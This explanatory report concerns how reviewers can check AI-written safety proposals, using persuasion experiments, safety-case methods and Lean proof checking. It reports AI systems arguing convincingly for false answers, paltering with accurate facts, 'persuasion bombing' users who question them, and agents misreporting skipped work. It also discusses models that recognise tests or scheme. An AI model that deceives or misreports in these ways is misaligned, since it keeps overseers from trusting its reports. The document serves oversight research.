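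AI systems that share training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) may make the same mistake in many papers, so a reviewer who compares the papers may be wrongly reassured that they agree. Human researchers can also share a mistake, as physicists did about the aether, but they have different brains and somewhat different educations. How much these shared errors matter depends on how a developer combines the papers into one assessment.

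The last reason is the most speculative. A sound solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts that people cannot follow, or on patterns that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. Unlike with an ordinary hidden error, reviewers would know that they had not understood the argument, and they could reject it. But they might be reluctant to reject it if earlier proposals from the same system had worked well, or if the system supplied a simple summary that seemed to make sense.

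### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Optimisation pressure might make wrong arguments more convincing. Persuasion experiments test how well people resist an AI that argues for something false. The most useful ones use questions with known right answers, so that each change of mind can be classed as an improvement or a mistake.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and could earn money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, misleading "illusion" problems and forecasts. One group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either one of the remaining 354 participants or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer on some questions and the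 wrong answer on others, and paid the human persuaders when they succeeded.

| Quiz takers' help | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Claude raised accuracy by 12 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15 when it argued for the wrong one, while human persuaders moved it by about 8 points in each direction. If a persuader argued for the right answer exactly half the time, quiz takers would average 70.2% with a human, the same as working alone, and 68.8% with Claude.

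People still rejected the wrong answers more than half the time. They chose wrong answers 46% of the time when Claude argued for them, 35% when human persuaders did, and about 30% when working alone.

A second experiment found that another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek won agreement 35% of the time, compared with 28% for humans. But the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human, and differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

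Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than people on the first question, but this lead shrank by roughly a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their agreement with Claude fell from 73% to 60%. There was no similar drop after a human persuader argued for a wrong answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people lose trust in an AI adviser once they catch it being wrong.

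Style may explain some of Claude's success. Its contributions averaged 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". People were more likely to follow persuaders who used such words. Cautious words such as "maybe" and "probably" made no clear difference. But the researchers only counted words, and confident wording may accompany other features of Claude's arguments that they did not measure.

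Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested more emotive topics in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Across three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

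| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after it argued for the theory | Change in belief after it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two versions, GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. With the safeguards removed, participants also rated its arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than its arguments against them (3.84). A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief back down to slightly below where it had started. So the increase could be reversed, provided somebody knew which claims were false and said so immediately.

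Requiring accurate arguments more than halved the effect of arguing for the theories, but did not remove it. An AI fact-checker rated the individual claims, and even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 8 to 13 points. GPT-4o could leave out context or place true facts side by side so that they suggested a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. A reviewer who has confirmed every experimental result in a safety proposal therefore still has to check the argument, because the proposer may have combined accurate results in a misleading way.

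Conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for false claims, since some turn out to be true. The researchers also selected undecided people, who may be easier to persuade than people with firm views, but a reviewer who opens a new proposal is often undecided too.

Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible the answers to commonsense questions were. On average, people found an answer more plausible after reading an AI's argument for it and less plausible after reading one against it. Most adults count as experts on common sense, so expertise does not seem to prevent this influence.

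### Professionals and expert persuaders

In those experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, but GPT-4 had no such instruction in a study of management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. That study is therefore closer to a reviewer questioning a research assistant. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 consultants took part. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes 72 who tried to check GPT-4's answers while using it to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

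When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually added statistics and other supporting material. If they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. After more challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing", and one of them, Kate Kellogg of MIT, concluded that the attempt to check the answers had triggered it.

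The study describes how GPT-4 replied, but a pushy reply doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Downes also points out that the model dates from 2023, and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He compares GPT-4 to a business student defending an analysis against a professor, which is reasonable if the analysis is good. The study is still a good reason not to treat a proposer's answers to follow-up questions as an independent check, because a confident defence may only show that the proposer is good at defending its work.

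*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg and Ibrahim, 2026) found that GPT-4 was as persuasive overall as professional political consultants on divisive American issues, and more persuasive on some. The comparison does not show whether people ended up with truer beliefs, because a political opinion usually has no correct answer.

### Persuasion by evidence

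A more reassuring reading of these results is that AI persuades mainly by supplying relevant facts. A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing good evidence is doing the job properly, and an AI that knows more than the reviewer should change the reviewer's mind fairly often.

Several findings support this view. Argyle (2025) found that messages that were tailored to the reader or drew the reader into a conversation were not clearly more persuasive than a generic AI-written message. If AI persuaded people by exploiting their individual weaknesses, tailoring should have helped more. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, readers who did not know who wrote the messages credited the AI-written ones with logical reasoning and clear facts, and the human ones with stories and personal experience. Temple Law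 School's *Bots Facts and Persuasion* (2025) lists other studies, recommended by the psychologist David Rand, in which AI systems used facts and evidence to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

Rand also worked on the 2026 conspiracy experiments, and some of their results favour the truth. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments barely affected how well it argued against conspiracy theories, but greatly weakened its arguments for them. Under this instruction, GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began favourably and then turned against the theory as it brought in the facts. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, very large changes of 40 points or more were twice as common among people who heard arguments against a theory (16%) as among those who heard arguments for one (8%).

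But people who respond to evidence can still reach a false conclusion if someone else selected the evidence. Without the instruction to be accurate, false and misleading evidence worked about as well as good evidence. An AI that writes a safety proposal often decides which experiments to run and which results to emphasise. Reviewers are better protected if they can choose and run their own experiments, or see the results the AI left out.

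The same article from Stanford also reports that people are more receptive to messages they disagree with when they learn that an AI wrote them, because they consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This could be a mistake when judging a safety proposal, since training for approval can make a model persuasive even without any intent to persuade.

### From quizzes to technical review

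A safety researcher can spend weeks on a proposal, run the code, consult colleagues and look up earlier work. By contrast, the quiz banned web searches, and the judges in Wen's experiment had only minutes per answer. The most striking failures in these experiments should therefore be less common where a reviewer can settle a claim by testing it.

Some of these advantages disappear on hard-to-supervise tasks. A reviewer can know a great deal about current models without knowing how a much more capable one will behave, and nobody can look up the answer. On such a question, an expert may be closer to a quiz taker who has never heard of the topic than to a programmer checking code. Extra time helps less if further thought leads experts to the same wrong conclusion.

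The decline in Claude's persuasiveness over the quiz also depended on quiz takers being sure of some answers, because they became more sceptical after Claude argued against those answers. Reviewers may know few answers for certain, which would give them few chances to catch a proposer being wrong, and their trust could keep growing without being deserved.

The evidence supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that AI systems can make wrong answers convincing to educated people who have limited time and no independent check. In the quiz, this effect was large enough to cancel the benefit of good advice. Nobody has measured how often alignment experts accept flawed full-length safety proposals written by AI. That rate could be much lower than in these experiments, or higher on judgements where experts share a mistaken assumption.

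### What helps a reviewer

Reviewers can write down their acceptance criteria before they read a proposal. For a method meant to make a chatbot honest, they might require that the chatbot lie in fewer than 1% of a set of test conversations the proposer has never seen, and that it remain as useful as before. An impressive chart about some other test then can't make up for missing this target. Written criteria also help when an agent labels skipped work a "documented limitation", an excuse Greenblatt describes, because any work the criteria require still counts as missing.

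None of the experiments above tests this practice, and it guards only against problems reviewers anticipated. The case for it is that a proposer cannot influence criteria that reviewers wrote before they saw its argument.

Some direct evidence supports slowing reviewers down. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment that added "friction" to the review of AI-written text, meaning a deliberate obstacle to accepting it uncritically. Accuracy improved, and the task did not take significantly longer. A short interruption that makes a reviewer look again may therefore be practical for routine use.

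Asking the AI for a fuller explanation is less reliable. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the consulting firm Okoone, describes an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which evaluators decided whether to pass or reject submissions. A bare recommendation from an AI moved their decisions closer to those of four experts, but extra transparency did not improve them. This is a second-hand account of a single experiment, though it fits the finding by Palta and colleagues that people shift toward whichever conclusion an AI's explanation supports.

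Explanations help when they give the reviewer something to check. A reviewer who is given a number's factors can check the claim that it is a semiprime, but a paragraph about why it is probably a semiprime would only make the claim sound more convincing. For a safety proposal, a useful explanation includes the raw test results, the code that produced them and a list of the experiments that failed.

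Walsh's article advises people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident stories. Greenblatt's experience suggests asking the AI directly whether it did everything it was told to do, since Opus tended to answer that question honestly even when its report had not been honest. He also found that his AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for. Human reviewers may benefit from similar instructions, though he did not test this.

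Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training reviewers carefully, and making agents point out the decisions a result depends on. They also mention the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and then revise them after seeing a summary of the others' views. They doubt that these measures will be enough, because better procedures cannot supply knowledge that none of the reviewers has.

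They also propose an experiment that would measure part of the problem. One team would have an AI hide errors in research papers, and another would try to find them with AI assistance. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it can count how many survive each kind of review and see what the surviving ones have in common. A high miss rate would be a good reason not to rely on a review process. A low one would not prove that the process is safe, because planted errors may differ from those that training produces by accident.

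## Splitting a proposal into checkable claims and trusted claims

A long safety proposal usually mixes claims that a reviewer could settle in an afternoon with claims that nobody can settle, and good writing makes them hard to tell apart. A reviewer can separate them by rewriting the argument as a tree of claims.

### The procedure

The reviewer puts the conclusion the developer would act on, such as "this model is safe to release", at the top of the tree. Below it the reviewer writes the claims that would together establish it, then splits each of them the same way. At every split, the reviewer asks whether all the lower claims could be true while the claim above them was false. If so, the proposer has left something out, and the reviewer adds it. The reviewer stops splitting a claim when somebody can name a check for it, or when splitting it further wouldn't make it easier to check.

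For each lowest-level claim, the reviewer writes down the check that could settle it, who or what performs the check, what must be true for the check to work, and what follows if the claim is false. It matters who performs the check because a test score that only the proposer has seen is a trusted claim until somebody else repeats the test. The consequences of a false claim help the reviewer decide which claims to examine most closely. For example, an error about how a model behaves when nobody is watching could be much worse than an error about running costs, which wastes money.

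Claims that no check can settle go on a list of trusted claims, along with any assumption the checks depend on that no other check covers. For example, if a program grades ten thousand conversations for honesty, the claim that it detects lies stays on the list until someone compares its grades with careful human ones.

Computer security has a similar list, called the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software whose faults could break the security of the whole system. A fault in a program outside it, such as a game, cannot give that program more access than the system's rules allow. The parts in the base are called "trusted" because people rely on them, whether or not they deserve it. Designers try to keep the base small so that people can examine all of it.

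A short list of trusted claims is useful for the same reason. But a computer's hardware and operating system stop outside programs from breaking the rules, and an argument has no such protection. A claim that the reviewer overlooks when drawing the tree can still be false and undermine the conclusion.

### What safety engineers record

Engineers in several industries already write arguments in this form, called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a strict method for building safety cases, partly to counter people's tendency to interpret evidence as favouring a system they are trying to get approved.

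*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every branch of an argument to end in evidence, an openly stated assumption, a doubt that people have decided to accept, or a reference to a separate argument. Assumptions and accepted doubts correspond to trusted claims, and evidence corresponds to checkable claims, though someone still has to decide what the evidence means.

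Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on an argument that an AI system would not enable new kinds of cyberattack. One illustrative claim was that operators would detect such an attack and take the AI offline within seven days. They split this into claims about each stage of the response, then added a claim that the stages follow one another without delay. If that added claim were false, each stage could meet its own deadline while the AI stayed online for two weeks. Assurance 2.0 requires an added claim like this, called a side-claim, wherever the lower claims would not otherwise guarantee the higher claim.

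The method also includes a record of doubts, called defeaters. A defeater may be that a claim is false, that the evidence is poor, or that the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. In the cyberattack example, a successful drill supported the claim about taking the AI offline, and the defeater was that staff might not follow the procedure under real pressure. Somebody has to answer each defeater, change the system or the argument, or knowingly accept the risk. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can survive two faults. Its designers may have good reason to expect no more than two on any mission, but they should still record their decision to accept the risk of a third.

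Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from the conclusion people want to draw from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. It found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour, because aircraft hit badly there had not come back to be counted. The count was accurate, but concluding from it that the fuselage needed the armour would have been a mistake. Safety proposals are open to the same kind of mistake wherever they infer safety from a test score.

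The method does not fully suit AI. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants, and they expect developers to understand almost completely how their system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an accurate tree for one will probably have more trusted claims at the bottom.

The list of trusted claims is more useful to a reviewer than a single probability for the whole tree, because it shows which doubts remain. Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives such a probability if the claims are independent and all must be true. On those assumptions, Barrett and colleagues found that an argument with only seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each to give 95% confidence in the whole. Similarly, a reviewer who is 90% sure of each of six claims should be only 53% sure of all six. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warned that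 the absolute figures mean little, and in August 2025 they stopped recommending this calculation for general use because it ignores how the claims support one another. A proposal can also get a higher figure by omitting a doubtful branch.

### Sorting claims by how people can judge them

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them, which helps a reviewer decide what sort of check to look for.

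In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurement improved, such as a model's error in predicting text or the rate at which it cheats on tests. "Normal science" covers mathematics and experiments whose results need interpretation. Its questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, are less clear-cut, but experts can usually settle them with further experiments or by working through a proof. In "conceptual research", people can only think about the work and argue over it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and forecasting the long-term future, where he thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

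The categories depend on which checks are available, not on how much insight the work took. Carlsmith doesn't count relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions and follow its mathematics. He does count forecasts, because people have to act on them before finding out whether they were right.

Claims can move from one category to another. When researchers first discussed whether a model might behave well in training to hide other aims, they could not test for it, but some of their ideas became testable as models improved. Carlsmith considers a safety case partly conceptual even when all its evidence comes from experiments, because someone has to combine the results into a judgement about risk.

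### An example with six claims

Suppose an AI proposes a training method to make its successor less deceptive. The method puts a model through conversations in which lying would help it and penalises the lies. The proposer has tried the method on a current model, and makes six claims:

1. A lemma (a small theorem used in a larger argument) limits how far the training can change the model.
2. The code implements the method.
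3. The training cuts deceptive answers from 20% to 5% on a benchmark of 1,000 conversations, without loss of capability.
4. The improvement reflects less deception, not a better ability to recognise the test.
5. The improvement will hold in the more capable successor.
6. The successor is therefore safe to deploy.

| Claim | Check, and who performs it | What the check depends on | If the claim is false | Sorted as |
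|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lemma | A mathematician or a proof checker follows the proof | The lemma's assumptions match the real training run | Training may have changed the model more than expected | Checkable |
| 2. Code | Engineers read and test it, and a second team rewrites it from the description | The description is precise, and this code produced the results | The results belong to some other method | Checkable |
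| 3. Benchmark | The reviewer's team repeats the tests with new conversations | The grader recognises deception, and the capability tests cover what matters | The method fails even on a current model, or makes it less useful | Checkable |
| 4. Not test recognition | Researchers disguise the tests as ordinary use and repeat them | The disguise works | The model may deceive people outside tests | Partly checkable |
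| 5. Successor | None before the successor exists | – | The successor may be deceptive despite the training | Trusted |
| 6. Safe to deploy | None | – | The developer releases a dangerous system | Trusted |

The lemma has a short proof. A model's weights are like the coordinates of a point, and training moves the point. If each of 1,000 training steps moves it by at most 0.01, it cannot end up more than 10 from where it started. But the reviewer cares about the model's behaviour, and a small change in the weights could change that a great deal, so the lemma can be true without being useful. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones on the same problem in software. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the usefulness of the specification is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

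The benchmark result is a number that anyone with access to the model can measure again, and chance is very unlikely to explain a 15-point drop over 1,000 conversations. However, the drop does little to show that the model has become more honest, because a model that had merely learned to recognise the test would probably improve too. Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite, and one measure of how well it does so is

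log [P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not-*C*)].

Here *E* is the evidence, *C* is the claim, and P stands for probability. Suppose the benchmark score had a 90% chance of improving whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to recognise the test. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the score gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

Disguised tests give stronger evidence about whether the model is more honest. Suppose the improvement would still appear on disguised tests with 80% probability if the model were more honest, but with only 20% probability if it had just learned to spot tests. The likelihood ratio is now 4, so if the improvement still appeared, a reviewer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should become 80% confident that the model is more honest. These probabilities are invented, and a real reviewer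 would have to estimate them. The claim is only partly checkable because the disguised tests may contain an unnoticed clue that lets the model recognize them.

The claim about the successor is a forecast, so it is still conceptual in Carlsmith's sense when the developer has to decide whether to use the method. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in ordinary software. A team checks that its method of marking test results works on one version of a system, then relies on it for the next version, whose requirements have changed slightly. The earlier check gives no evidence about the changed requirements unless the team knows more about how the marking works. The successor in the example differs from the tested model in capability, which might affect how well it can deceive people and recognise tests.

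The final claim would not follow even if the other five were true. A perfectly honest model could still help a criminal, or delete important files by mistake and then truthfully report it. The argument needs a side-claim that deception is the only serious danger, or that the developer has dealt with all the others. If the proposer hasn't supplied one, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing "something missing here" in its place so that nobody forgets the gap.

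### Judgement calls inside checkable claims

One objection is that sorting claims this way can make the checkable ones look more solid than they are. Bowkis and colleagues find that seemingly crisp tasks contain small judgements.

For the benchmark claim, for example, someone had to choose the conversations and decide what counts as deception. Suppose the benchmark counts only false statements. Before training, the model makes false statements in 20% of conversations and misleads people by leaving out important facts in another 10%. After training, the figures are 5% and 25%. The benchmark shows a large improvement, but the model still deceives people in 30% of conversations, the same share as before. Repeating the test would confirm the score but would not reveal the misleading omissions.

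The claim "without loss of capability" also depends on a judgement. If the model's score on a mathematics test falls from 71% to 70%, someone must decide whether that is a loss. The test does not measure whether the model has become worse at writing.

The reviewer can split the benchmark claim again, into "the score fell" and "the score measures deception". Repeating the test can settle whether the score fell, but deciding what it measures takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. It is probably true in this example, because people can read a sample of conversations and discuss which ones are deceptive. Splitting would less clearly help with a claim about how a far more capable system will behave.

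The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat "checkable" as meaning "free of judgement". The procedure is still worth using, because reviewers can record these judgements among the things each check depends on. Noticing them is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could write a countercase, an argument that the system lacks the property its developers claim. A team trying to show that the trained model is still deceptive would have a reason to look for misleading omissions, which the original team might never have considered.

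### Asking for a different form of proposal

A reviewer can ask the proposer to revise a proposal so that more of it is checkable. The proposer can often replace an uncheckable claim with a narrower one that reviewers can verify, or replace a prediction with a measurement and a rule for acting on the result.

| Original claim | What the reviewer asks for instead | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
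| 1. Lemma limits the change | Measure how far the weights moved, and test a list of important behaviours before and after training | The list covers the behaviours that matter |
| 2. Code implements the method | Put the limit on each training step in a short, separate program with an exact specification | The specification is right, and no update bypasses the program |
| 3. Benchmark improves without loss of capability | Let reviewers choose new conversations, define deception and set the largest acceptable loss in advance | The definition and the capability tests are good enough |
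| 4. Less deception, not test recognition | State in advance which results on disguised tests would refute the claim | The disguised tests contain no unnoticed clue |
| 5. Improvement holds in the successor | Train the successor, keep it isolated and test it before anyone uses it | The isolation holds, and the successor doesn't recognise the tests |
| 6. Successor is safe to deploy | Allow a small, reversible trial with stated limits | The list of dangers in the trial is complete |

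The change to the code follows the same idea as a small trusted computing base. Suppose the training software has 20,000 lines, and an error in any of them could break the limit on how far each step moves the weights. If every update must pass through a separate 20-line program that enforces the limit, engineers can concentrate on checking those lines and making sure nothing bypasses them. The other lines may still contain errors that ruin training, but those errors can't break the limit. A program this short is also easier to formally prove correct.

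The original proposal predicted that the improvement would last in the successor. The reviewer's version instead has the developer train the successor in isolation, run the disguised tests, and stop if more than 5% of its answers are deceptive. This lets the developer measure the successor directly rather than rely on the prediction. But the successor may recognize the tests, and a more capable model may be better at this. The developer must also trust that the isolation holds during testing.

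The reviewer could also ask the proposer to predict how well the method will work on three existing models of increasing capability, and have another team test the method on them. If the improvement shrinks as the models become more capable, the developer has good reason to doubt that it will hold in the successor. If the predictions come true, the forecast for the successor becomes more believable, but it is still a forecast because the successor is outside the range anyone has tested.

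The claim that a successor is "safe to deploy" changes the most when it is made easier to check. The proposer might instead claim that 50 employees can safely use the successor for a month, on a system with no internet access, for tasks whose results people can undo. Engineers can check the network connection and the list of users, and the reviewer can examine the permitted tasks. The narrower claim leaves fewer dangers for the argument to cover, though these checks don't settle whether the successor is safe.

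Aviation uses a version of this approach. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing a single system for that long would take around 115,000 years. But at first the manufacturer needs confidence only in the first few aircraft over their first few months, and their safe operation then supports wider use. Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation starts from strong confidence, such as 95%, that the design has no critical faults, which engineers have to justify with other evidence. AI developers have less evidence to justify such confidence. A successful trial would also be much weaker evidence if the successor were scheming, because the successor might behave well until it had more access.

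The replacements have drawbacks. The developer wanted permission to release the successor but gets a month's trial with 50 people. Isolation and extra tests take time, which may be scarce if competitors are moving faster. Some replacements may also be impossible, for instance if the successor's main use requires the internet.

A preference for checkable claims can mislead reviewers. A proposer that earns approval for claims that pass their checks may learn to supply dozens of them, including many that have little to do with safety. The reviewer can guard against this by asking what would follow if each claim were false. If a claim could be false without affecting the decision, confirming it gives the developer no reason to go ahead, and the reviewer can remove it from the tree.

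## Proof checkers and other narrow tools

The most dependable checks in a tree of claims come from programs that do only one thing. A calculator can check a factorisation no matter who proposed it, and a proof checker is unaffected by confident wording. Such a program can be short enough for people to read in full. It also works the same way on every proposal, so each year that experts look for faults and find none is further evidence that it will work on the next proposal.

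Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 proofs and only one is valid. A human reviewer who accepts 10% of invalid proofs would approve about 100 of them. A proof checker that works correctly would approve only the valid one, however unreliable the proposer is. But it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the file, so people still have to decide whether that is the statement they need.

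### The parts of a formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Suppose a proposer claims that no training step moves any of a model's settings by more than 10 units. The settings are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the training program never lets a step raise a setting by more than 10. A Lean file for the claim might read:

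```lean
def moved (old new : Nat) : Nat := new - old

theorem within_limit (old new : Nat) (h : new ≤ old + 10) :
    moved old new ≤ 10 := by
  unfold moved
  omega
```

The first line defines `moved` as the new value minus the old one. The next two lines contain the statement that for any natural numbers `old` and `new`, if `new` is at most `old + 10`, then `moved old new` is at most 10. The label `h` is a name for the assumption about the training program.

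The proof follows the word `by`. Its first step replaces `moved` with its definition. The second calls `omega`, a program that searches for proofs about whole-number arithmetic. Lean users call such programs tactics.

A tactic can be long and contain bugs, but a reviewer doesn't have to trust it. It must produce a complete proof in Lean's logical language. A much smaller program called the kernel then checks that proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, describes the kernel as having the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in that language. If a tactic such as `omega` made a mistake, the kernel would reject the result. An AI that writes Lean proofs can likewise use any search method, as long as the kernel accepts the resulting proof.

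A proof may also use axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean supplies three standard ones, and a file can add others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or inconsistent axioms undermine the foundations of proofs. A proposer who added the axiom that 0 equals 1 could prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

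The proof above is valid, but the proposer's claim is false. Suppose a training step changes a setting from 100 to 20. The assumption holds, because 20 is less than 110. The setting has moved by 80 units, far beyond the limit. But natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 20 − 100 as 0, and the file counts this as no change.

The fault is in the definition, which ignores decreases. A correct version would count movement in both directions:

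```lean
def moved (old new : Nat) : Nat := (new - old) + (old - new)
```

With this definition, `moved 100 20` is 80. The theorem is now false, so the kernel would reject any attempt to prove it. The proposer would have to change the training program to limit decreases too.

A proposer could make this mistake without meaning to deceive. If training rewards an AI for proofs that the kernel accepts, it may learn to favour definitions that make theorems easier to prove, just as training on human approval can lead it to favour a badly chosen honesty test.

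A person therefore has to read the statement, including its assumptions, and decide whether it expresses the original claim. They also have to check the definitions it uses and confirm that the proof adds no axioms. A quick way to test a definition is to try cases with known answers. Calculating `moved 100 20` in Lean would have revealed this error immediately.

### Which Lean check to use

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks. The right check depends on whether the author was honestly trying to write a valid proof or might be trying to mislead. For this purpose, the guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

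| Check | What it adds | What the reviewer still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches an unfinished or faulty proof of this theorem | Imported files are complete and add no false axioms |
| List of axioms | Catches unfinished proofs and added axioms in everything the theorem depends on | The authors of imported files are honest |
| `lean4checker`, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches theorems that a program added without a check | Imported files don't change the statement's meaning or attack the computer |
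| `comparator`, which compares the theorem with the reviewer's own statement | Catches tampering with the statement or the reviewer's computer | The reviewer's statement, the isolated environment, `comparator`, the kernel and Lean's logic |

The check marks alone are weak evidence. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and a theorem can show check marks even if another theorem it depends on contains `sorry`. The theorem's list of axioms reveals the gap, because Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom.

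For an AI-written safety proposal, `comparator` is the natural choice. The reviewer writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool accepts only a proof of exactly that statement. This is a mechanical version of writing acceptance criteria in advance. `comparator` would not have helped a reviewer who copied the faulty definition of `moved` into that file.

### How AI-written mathematics has fared

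Mathematics offers the best evidence so far of what happens when AI systems write more proofs than people can comfortably read. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five unsolved problems from their own field, combinatorial optimisation. They chose problems they thought a strong student could solve within a day, though the fifth turned out to be harder. GPT-5 nearly solved three, and in one case refuted their conjecture. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing at first, even to the specialists who had set the problems, and only detailed examination exposed deep flaws. Five problems are too few to estimate an error rate, and later models are much stronger.

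Checking is much easier when somebody has already stated the problem in Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With a budget of $50 per attempt, the models resolved 147 of them. With $200 per attempt, the best model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100. The test software had to guard against cheating, but nobody needed to judge whether a proof sounded right. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so the results are better evidence that easy checking is useful than that the resolved conjectures were important.

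On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some with Lean proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

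Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

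A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI claims that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Its proof concerns versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

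The Lean proof does not match the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The paper bounds one function using four extra derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different estimate by a different argument. The Lean proof therefore cannot confirm that the paper's reasoning is correct. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

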